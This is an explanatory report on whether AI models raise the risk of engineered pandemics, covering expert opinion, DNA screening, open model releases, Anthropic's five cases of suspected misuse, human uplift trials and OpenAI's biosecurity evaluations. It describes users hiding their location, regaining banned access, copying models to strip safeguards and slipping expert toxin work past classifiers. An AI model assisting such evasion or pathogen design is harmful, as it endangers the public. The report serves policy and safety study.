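Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that few people have both the skill and the desire to kill on a huge scale, and that AI could remove the need for skill. In an essay quoted by Transformer, he writes that renting a powerful AI "gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people", and that there may be many such people. A model can serve millions of users at once, whereas a human specialist can advise only a few people and may report one who asks alarming questions. Any flaw in a model's safeguards is also present in every copy of it.

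Trained biologists rarely seem to use their skills for violence. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year, as Transformer notes, and many more people have advanced training now than 25 years ago, yet attacks have remained extremely rare. If almost no one who could make a weapon wants to, giving more people the ability might not add many attackers.

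The number of potential attackers a model adds depends on how many people gain the ability to cause a pandemic. Suppose one capable person in 10 million would try. The expected number of attackers would be 0.01 among 100,000 capable people and 10 among 100 million. The true share is unknown and may differ between the two groups. Biologists spend years in training, work among colleagues and have careers to lose, so their good record might not carry over to everyone with access to a model.

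Experts disagree about which users to worry about. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about sophisticated actors than novices, since a disgruntled virologist with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person. In a September 2026 survey of over 100 national security experts, respondents thought that AI's chief threat was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that 70% of them believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. These are opinions rather than measurements, but they differ a good deal from those of August 2024, when experts from OpenAI, the research organisation RAND and elsewhere said that the language models of the day did not increase the risk (Axios,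 *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, 2024).

Even if the premise is right, it may apply to a different kind of AI. Kaelber argues that the key tools for biological design are not chatbots, so slowing down frontier models or strengthening their safeguards probably wouldn't prevent biological threats as it might prevent cyberattacks. However, a researcher told Transformer that within a few years AI agents will probably run these tools for users and explain the results in plain language. A general model would then supply the expertise needed to use the specialised tools.

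### Defences built around known agents

Much of the protection against biological weapons depends on knowing what to look for. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences. A diagnostic test usually detects a particular agent, and a vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones. A sufficiently new pathogen might not be on the list, and doctors might have neither a test nor a vaccine for it. There is already some evidence of the problem in screening. Microsoft discovered in 2025 that the checks missed some AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins and hurried out software patches to reduce the vulnerability, according to Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*

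Kaelber thinks that people overstate how new such a pathogen would be. In Kaelber's view, AI tools already let moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses, but they cannot invent a virus from nothing. An attack in the near future would therefore involve a relative of a known virus, and the best defence would be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses.

Some defences don't depend on a list. A British programme called mSCAPE analyses all the genetic material in a sample, so scientists don't have to know in advance which pathogen they are looking for. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*, from the international vaccine alliance Gavi, notes that the programme wasn't designed to find AI-created viruses, but that systems able to detect unusual organisms could become more valuable.

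Speed is the main difficulty. If infections double every four days, a health service that notices an outbreak four weeks late faces seven doublings, or 128 times as many cases. Harvard's Belfer Center judges that outbreak detection in the United States is still too reactive for AI-enabled threats, because health systems often identify a disease after it has begun to spread. Preparedness also varies widely between countries, which Gavi calls one of the biggest weaknesses in global biosecurity. The fourth premise is therefore a fair description of current defences. It would become weaker if governments could detect and contain an unfamiliar disease within days.

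### Releases that nobody can undo

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later, ban a user or withdraw the model, but it cannot do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. According to Transformer, most biological design tools are already beyond this kind of control because their makers published them openly. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and whether it was openly available.

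Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent all copying, because another company can train its own model on that model's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several Chinese laboratories doing this with Claude on a large scale. The original model's safeguards do not carry over to the copy, and Anthropic found in its own research that a copy can help people gain dangerous capabilities in biology even when the answers it was trained on contain little biology.

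BlueDot's *How AI could enable catastrophic pandemics* (2025) reported that Chinese language models had similar abilities to American ones but complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Holding back a release achieves much less when a rival's unprotected model can do the same things. This is a reason to act before an ability becomes common, and the ability to create new pathogens is not yet common.

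The most important objection to restricting access is that the same ability serves medicine. Viruses that attack bacteria could treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure, and newly designed viral shells could carry gene therapies into the body. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind researcher's remark that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. The company does not offer protein design for general use in its most capable model, according to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026). Kaelber expects AI in biology to deliver cures before harms, whereas nuclear fission produced a bomb before a power station.

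Deaths from a delayed medicine are also more certain than deaths from a hypothetical pandemic. A ban on the ability could easily cause more deaths than it prevented. But the argument's conclusion is about wide access. Under trusted access, only vetted people can use the less restricted model, which would keep part of the benefit. Suppose that open access to the ability would save 30,000 lives a year through better medicines, and that trusted access would save 25,000, because some good researchers would be refused or delayed. Restricting access would then lead to 5,000 more deaths a year from disease. If it also prevents the 20,000 expected deaths in the earlier example, it is worthwhile. If the risk is a tenth as large, it prevents only 2,000 deaths and does more harm than good.

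The case for restriction depends on the size of the risk and on how much of the benefit remains when users must be vetted, both of which are hard to estimate. Developers can preserve more of the benefit by making it quick and easy for legitimate scientists to get access.

### The viruses that AI designed

In August 2026 the journal *Science* published an experiment in which Stanford researchers used an AI model to design new viruses, then made them in a laboratory. The viruses infect only bacteria. When the work first appeared as a preprint in September 2025, BlueDot counted 16 of them and noted that several were more infectious than the natural viruses used as templates. According to Live Science's *AI can now be used to design brand-new viruses*, they may differ enough from existing strains to count as new species. But Scientific American reports that they are more than 90% similar to certain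 known viruses, which fits Kaelber's view that AI produces variations on what already exists.

The experiment removes one doubt about the argument by showing that a model can propose the complete genome of a working virus. It is weaker evidence about who could do this. The designs came from a specialised model rather than a chatbot, and Guerra stresses that the work took elite scientists, excellent equipment and the resources to design, test and optimise hundreds of candidates. Guerra also writes that AI models are not yet advanced enough to design viruses that infect humans.

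The model's developers had left viruses that infect plants or animals out of its training data. This precaution was voluntary, and because the model is open-source, other people can train it further and have already adapted it for other tasks. Nobody knows how much protection the omission gives. Allison Berke of RAND told Scientific American that it is unclear whether a model would need data on a particular group of viruses to recreate one of them, or could do so from a more general collection. If general data is enough, leaving out a few datasets would achieve little. Berke is also unsure how fast the ability is improving, and whether the first signs of it mean that full viral design is a year or six months away.

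Axios reports that designing a virus that targets bacteria is still many steps short of designing one that targets humans. Jha accepts that many barriers remain but asks how likely it is that nobody will succeed in the next five years, given how many people are working on the subject. This seems a better question than whether today's models can do it, because safeguards take time to build and developers need them before the ability arrives.

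### Anthropic's five cases

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for work that could help develop biological weapons. It said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published such evidence before. The scientists were in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models, and they had hidden their location.

Three of the cases involved viruses. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger property. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work would take place at a military institute. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the operator of the service behind them regained access within days. In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on a virus with pandemic potential.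 Classifiers on the stronger models had limited this researcher to two of the weakest models, and Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted a full grant application for virus research in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, and the classifiers did not block the work.

The other two cases involved designing toxins, which cannot spread from person to person, so they have little bearing on pandemics. Both projects had largely medical aims, though one of the researchers asked Claude to keep the descriptions of certain substances vague in progress reports.

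None of this establishes that anyone meant to make a weapon. Anthropic writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and it does not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* describes an interview in which the company explained that research into a vaccine can look much like research into a weapon. A scientist with no interest in weapons would also have to hide to use a service that excludes their country, so concealment doesn't prove intent either.

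A researcher can contribute to a weapons programme without knowing it. The Soviet Union's programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. This may be why readers drew such different conclusions from the same cases. Andrew Weber, a senior fellow at the Council on Strategic Risks who reviewed the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples", according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is right because Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

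The cases were also selected from the most notable activity. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of use associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

For this argument, the cases are mainly evidence that trained scientists find general models useful and will go to some trouble to get them. They provide almost no evidence about novices. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, so the classifier largely let through expert work on new toxins. This weakness is an example of the problem described in the fourth premise. Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such technical work, and that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities.

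### Scientists who think existing controls suffice

Quite a few scientists consider current measures adequate, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition. Kaelber rejects a view of this kind, which holds that designing a virus is so difficult that AI will add nothing to what the best humans can do, and that any attacker, even a state, would need so much top expertise that production is unfeasible. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy among the dismissive biologists. Both are AI experts with experience designing synthetic viruses, so their doubts don't come from ignorance of the technology.

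Their central point is sensible. A pathogen has to be made in a physical place with physical materials, no matter how it was designed, and rules on laboratory safety, genetic modification and dangerous pathogens already apply there. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Scientific American that the challenge is to connect these rules to the new ability to design biology on a computer. Manheim went further, telling Transformer that most of what people should do to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI".

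Even if physical controls matter most, the present ones may not be good enough. Many DNA suppliers check their orders voluntarily, and the Belfer Center reports that US rules do not bind all private suppliers. Kaelber thinks the danger is real but would not end civilisation, and that dismissing it leads to complacency. The evidence favours this middle position. The newly designed viruses undermine the claim that AI has nothing to add, but the effort that went into making them suggests that a chatbot user could not soon do the same alone.

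### The case for layered defence

If every safeguard has gaps, it makes sense to use several. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that he believes in the "Swiss cheese model", in which each layer of defence has holes but the holes are in different places. If three layers each stop 80% of attempts and fail independently, 8 attempts in 1,000 get past all three. In practice the layers will not be fully independent, because an attacker skilled enough to defeat one is more likely to defeat the next.

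RAND published a plan of this kind in August 2026, with Guerra as lead author. According to Owens, its nine measures serve four purposes: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse and deterring attacks. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on what happens after an attack begins, with separate chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

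Screening DNA orders has the broadest support of any measure. Guerra explains that a mandatory system would require suppliers to verify that a customer is a legitimate researcher, keep a record of every order and check it against a list of dangerous sequences. The same rules should cover sales of the machines that make DNA. The chief executives of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed legislation. Unlike model safeguards, screening applies whichever model the customer used, and even if the customer used none. Guerra calls it necessary but not sufficient, partly because the lists cannot yet cover threats that nobody has seen.

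As another layer of protection, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues propose restricting access to data that would teach a model how to make viruses more transmissible or harmful, with tiers similar to laboratory safety levels. Scientific American reports that policymakers also worry about blocking useful research. To address this concern, Guerra proposes in Owens that more biological data be produced for curing diseases, with only legitimate scientists given access to the most dangerous part.

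ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis by Guerra, which concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that governments mostly have to deter a state programme. Guerra describes two ways to do that. An attacker has to expect punishment if investigators can trace an engineered virus to its source, and has less to gain if health services can contain an outbreak quickly. Rapid containment deters potential attackers only if they have seen it happen, so Guerra wants governments to respond rapidly to natural outbreaks anywhere in the world.

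A faster response would also reduce expected deaths. If better defences cut the toll of the imagined pandemic from 20 million to 2 million, the same 0.1-point rise in its probability would mean 2,000 expected deaths a year instead of 20,000, and a developer would have a stronger case for wider access. Neither an AI company nor a single country can build most of these defences alone. Guerra warns that no early warning system or set of access controls will work if it covers only half the globe, which makes cooperation with China essential.

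## What laboratory trials with people can show

Researchers can test whether AI models make untrained people better at laboratory work, as long as the work is harmless. But these tests are slow, and most of what developers know about their models comes from quicker tests on a computer.

### From written questions to the laboratory bench

The simplest test is a list of written questions, which researchers can put to every new model. Some are practical, such as why an experiment failed. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Until then, companies could treat a score below the experts' as a reason to think a model was safe. A score above the experts' is harder to interpret, because a person may be unable to act on a model's correct answer.

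Computer-based tasks take more steps and use messier information. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 routine tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. Tests built from the tidy figures in scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and conflicting observations that everyday laboratory work produces.

In a simulated laboratory, the model has to decide what to do next. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. A simulation can show whether a model keeps to a sensible plan over many steps, but it contains only the failures its designers thought to include.

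None of these tests involves a human user, but in real use people have to know what to ask, which details to mention and when to distrust an answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study of medical advice, found that language models working alone identified the right conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified relevant conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group.

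In a wet-lab trial, people do physical laboratory work with or without a model. This tests skills that a written exercise cannot, such as handling tiny volumes, keeping samples free of contamination and noticing that cells look unhealthy. This kind of trial comes closest to the danger that the thresholds describe, but few organisations have run one. *Indicator Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) compared seven developers and listed a trial with human participants only for Anthropic. That trial involved no laboratory work. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for obtaining a biological weapon, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

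### How a randomised trial measures uplift

The organisers of a trial first recruit people similar to those the threshold concerns. For a threshold about novices, these might be students with little laboratory experience. The organisers then randomly assign each participant to one of two arms, one with access to AI models and the internet and the other with access to only the internet. If participants could choose their arm, the keener or more able ones might all pick the models, and it would be unclear whether the models or the people explained the result.

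The organisers set proxy tasks, which are harmless but require some of the same skills as dangerous ones. Before the trial starts, they write down what counts as success and which comparison matters most, so that they can't pick the most striking result afterwards. The staff who assess the samples should not know which arm each sample came from. Participants always know which arm they are in, because they can tell whether they have been given a chatbot.

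At the end, the organisers compare the share of people who succeeded in each arm. This is simple arithmetic, but it can mislead when few people succeed. Suppose that 4 of 75 people succeed without a model and 8 of 75 succeed with one. The success rate has doubled, from 5.3% to 10.7%. The difference is 5.3 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one trial to another, is

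√(0.053 × 0.947 / 75 + 0.107 × 0.893 / 75) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8.6 points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to +14 points. The same result could come from a model that slightly hinders people or from one that raises their success rate from 5% to 19%.

Among the 150 people in the trial, those with the model succeeded twice as often as those without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The result is poor evidence about the model's effect on anyone else, and readers could easily mistake the lack of a significant effect for evidence that the model was harmless. The trial would need about 400 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from this baseline success rate.

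### The Active Site trial

From June to August 2025, the research group Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people worked in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

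Most participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, so they were a reasonable match for the novices described in the thresholds for known threats. They were probably more able than average, since those who took a reasoning test scored about 115, against a norm of 100.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the model arm and 76 to the internet arm. People in the model arm could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers. In the internet arm, the organisers blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning which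 arm they were in.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three formed the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a participant completed all three. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as many times as they liked.

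| Task | With models | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
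| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

Only 4 people in the model arm and 5 in the internet arm completed the core sequence. Two more successes in the model arm would have put it ahead. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out that models doubled novices' chances. It does count against the gap of almost 22 percentage points that the organisers had planned for. They had assumed, from pilot simulations, that 18.8% would succeed without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rates observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

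The clearest sign that models helped was in growing cells. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but reached it among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, where 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without (P = 0.025). A P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. The second result calls for caution because excluding people who dropped out can undo some of the balance that random assignment created. Hong and colleagues also tested four tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so if the tests were independent there was about a 19% chance that at least one would look significant by luck. However, the group with models also finished this task about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

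Partial progress showed the same pattern. Hong and colleagues divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model arm than of the control arm reached the step. They also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI access would multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is better treated as a prediction to test in the next trial than as a finding. Still, the results fit a modest benefit better than no benefit or a transformative one.

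Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do a delicate procedure teaches more than reading about it. However, the internet arm had no models to choose, and the model arm could split its votes among several, so the ranking is weaker evidence against AI than it seems. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those in the internet arm became more convinced that models would have helped.

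Many people had expected a bigger effect. In a companion study, biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) forecast that 12% of participants would complete the core sequence without models and 27% with them. METR, one of whose researchers helped lead the trial, writes that the result caused several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

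### The same generation of models on a screen

A second study found far more uplift from the same generation of models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, all done on a computer ("in silico"). The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers.

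In the study, ten people without a scientific background, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between working with models and without them, so each person served as their own comparison. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience took on longer coding tasks. Most did a single task, either with models or without. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

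The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for novices with models as for novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, or roughly three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, but novices with models still got more than four in five problems wrong. The scoring was strict, since several tests required people to select every correct statement in a list.

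Novices with AI models did better than experts on three of the four tests for which researchers had experts' scores. In one test of practical virology, the novices averaged 28% with models and 5% without, and the experts averaged 22%. The experts could not use AI and had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so having more time may explain some of the novices' advantage.

Models made no clear difference on one of the eight tests, where people scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Everyone taking that test had received the key scientific paper, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the task mainly required interpreting a source rather than finding it. If so, much of the uplift on the other tests may have come from finding the right information quickly. This test had other problems, including incomplete instructions and some refusals by the models, so it cannot show whether this explanation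 is right.

The models often did better alone than when novices used them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored 61% alone, while novices using models scored 42%. Novices beat the models on a test of very hard questions, but a few participants had found some of those questions online, which may have helped them. Most participants with models tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when different models disagreed, which may well have led some to choose the wrong answer.

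Nearly 90% of participants with access to models gave no sign that safeguards had hindered them. This figure includes people who didn't mention safeguards, so it doesn't show that they were easy to overcome, but it suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 did little to slow these users down.

### Hands-on skill and bad advice

Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. Part of the explanation is that laboratory work requires several things to go right at once. Suppose that a model doubles the share of novices who arrive at a correct plan, from 40% to 80%, and that 13% of people with a correct plan manage the physical work. With 75 people in each arm, a written test would find 30 successes without the model and 60 with it, a difference too large to attribute to chance. A wet-lab trial of the same model would find about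 4 successes without it and 8 with it, which is also a doubling but, as in the earlier example, is inconclusive because the numbers are so small.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than in a test on a screen, where they only lose marks. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, people who had models and said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. In a laboratory, a confident mistake can use up days of work before anyone notices, and a novice may then blame poor technique for a fault in the plan.

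This seems to have happened in the Active Site trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at a part of the DNA task that people could complete entirely on a computer, choosing the right materials and a suitable method. In the original analysis, 56 people in the model arm had requested the right materials but only 12 of them succeeded, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

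But many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 people in the model arm used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked. Of these, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the physical part could have been as high as 41%, about twice the 21% that the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models' errors may account for part of the low uplift. Assembling DNA was also the only one of the five tasks in which the model arm did worse than the internet arm, though the difference was small enough to be chance.

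The reanalysis bears on an older argument that laboratory skill is mostly tacit, meaning hard to write down or teach, so a chatbot can't supply it and inexperience will stop most would-be attackers. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They see expert judgment, rather than basic skill, as the real barrier, and argue that security experts should not rely on inexperience to keep people safe.

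Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are easy to learn because many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and thousands of school pupils and students enter an annual competition to engineer living things. But most of these people had teachers, and an attacker working in secret might not. The Active Site trial is better evidence because its participants had no teachers. More than half of the internet arm learned to grow cells using only websites and videos, which supports Jia and colleagues. But only 5 of the 76 completed the core sequence in eight weeks. Jia and colleagues think that learning to run a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, so a longer trial might have found many more successes in both arms.

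Automated laboratories could also reduce the practical skill that a user needs. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still had to build AutoDNA, prepare and replenish its supplies, and fix some equipment failures. Its demonstrations did not involve living cells, and its developers did not test whether a novice could use it for anything dangerous.

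The trial's results probably overstate what real attackers could do in some ways and understate it in others. Success was easier than it would be in practice because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. But they were also forbidden to study outside their sessions, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine. A determined attacker would not face the study ban or the eight-week limit, and would have more reason to learn how to get the most from a model. Within the trial, however, people who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, while people with higher reasoning scores were.

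### Trials that end after the models have changed

A developer usually has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, which is far too short for a wet-lab trial. During the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, developers launched four frontier models, according to METR. Hong and colleagues published the trial's results in February 2026, six months after the last session, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out nine months after that.

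METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading sets of biology questions. Finding people who could organise the trial was harder than funding it, since the work occupied a team of four for more than a year. METR suggests running trials about twice a year and using written tests for each new model in between. The trials would show whether the written tests were still a good guide.

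This plan might leave a dangerous model on the market for months before a trial revealed the danger. METR accepts this risk for models that a developer runs on its own computers, but not for irreversible releases or cases where the possible harm in the meantime would be intolerable. It also advises developers to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

An old trial can also stay useful if researchers check whether new models still make the mistakes that held its participants back. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models made several serious errors that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models handled badly worded questions much worse. A rough calculation shows how much better advice could have changed the trial's result. In the model arm, 60 people requested materials for the DNA task. If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan, and 41%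 of them had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. That would have been a success rate of 32% for the model arm, compared with 18% for the internet arm.

This is probably too optimistic, because the people who found a workable plan in 2025 may also have been the most capable in the lab, and it concerns only one task out of five. But the 14-point gap is close to the 15 points that METR gives as an example of a result with implications for policy. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still wrote that future studies could find greater uplift from newer models. The mid-2025 results are therefore weak grounds for confidence about the models now on sale.

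Even a large effect in the trial would not directly measure the increase in risk. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters in the companion study associated a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people with a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which models made novices five times as successful. Presumably they thought that likelihood depended on more than novices' laboratory skill. Their risk forecasts moved noticeably closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's answers, so the evidence may have reduced disagreement even though it was statistically weak.

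### Why novices say little about experts

The Active Site trial tested whether novices could do work that biologists already know how to do, whereas the thresholds for novel threats concern experts attempting something new. A model that doesn't help novices could still help experts, because experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason trained researchers have reported good results with AI while the novices gained so little. A model might also teach standard techniques very well but offer nothing to a specialist doing new research.

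A trial with experts would be much harder to run. METR points out that expert teams are difficult to recruit and that success in original research is hard to define. Staff in the novice trial could check each sample against a known standard, but no such standard exists for a new design. The most direct way to find out whether a dangerous design works would be to make it, so the organisers would have to use a harmless design problem and argue that success at it is evidence of ability at the dangerous one. METR also warns that such studies need closer oversight because the research itself could be misused.

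Recruiting enough specialists would also be difficult. A direct test of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons would compare teams that have the model with teams that have a world-leading specialist, and there might be only hundreds of such specialists. A trial with 75 teams in each arm would need 75 of them for the comparison group alone, and if few teams succeeded, the result could still be as uncertain as that of the Cambridge trial. METR still thinks trials with experts are feasible and wants researchers to start piloting them now, while there is time to improve the methods.

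## How developers judge whether a model can help design a new pathogen

Developers cannot directly test whether a model can help design a new pathogen, because a positive result would be the event the threshold is meant to prevent. They instead use proxy tasks and ask specialists to judge what those tasks don't cover.

Before testing a model, a company that works this way decides which steps hold experts back, picks a proxy task for each, and chooses the score at which it would start to worry. It then has to get the model to do as well as it can on those tasks, which evaluators call elicitation. A mistake at any point could lead the company to clear a dangerous model.

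### OpenAI's tests and cut-offs

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High but not Critical in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026) found that the model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra, released in September, on the tests for High and slightly better overall on those for Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both sets of tests and gives the earlier model's scores.

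In the tests for High, a model must solve practical laboratory problems, which OpenAI believes are one of the main obstacles for novices. The cut-offs are based on the results of people with PhDs or similar training who took the same tests. On three tests, the cut-off is roughly the score that the top fifth of these experts reached. On the fourth, it is the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

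| Test for High | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Knowledge that people usually gain only by doing the work | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The table includes the last column because a model trained to decline dangerous questions also declines some test questions. OpenAI deliberately gives the model too much credit by counting each refusal as a correct answer. On the third test, whether GPT-6 Astra scores above the cut-off depends on how refusals are counted. The scores imply that, of 60 questions, it answered 38 correctly, got 6 wrong and declined 16 in whole or in part. Its score is below the cut-off if refusals count as wrong and above it if they count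 as correct. Leaving them out gives 86%, which is also above the cut-off.

Three of the four adjusted scores were above the threshold, so OpenAI took the precaution of treating the model as High. It might reverse this decision after further laboratory trials. OpenAI thinks two of the tests may be saturated, meaning models now do so well that the scores no longer distinguish good models from better ones.

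OpenAI lists creative ideas and the design of novel pathogens among the important obstacles to reaching the Critical level, and its tests for that level cover the design part. In these tests, a model has to predict the results of experiments that scientists have already done. Three of the four use data that the scientists had not published, so the model could not have seen the answers in training.

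| What the model predicts in the tests for Critical | Cut-off | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which variants of a viral shell used in gene therapy assemble well | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
| How small changes affect a well-studied human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How virus proteins interact with the cells of different mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear next in a virus that infects bacteria | 9.40 (lower is better) | 12.58 | Not given |

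The table shows the better score where OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra both with and without its safety training. The model missed all four cut-offs, narrowly for gene therapy and by a wide margin on the other three. The mutation test measures how much probability the model gave to the mutations that appeared. If the score is an average of natural logarithms, as is usual, the cut-off corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 12,000 for a typical real mutation, and GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to about 1 in 290,000.

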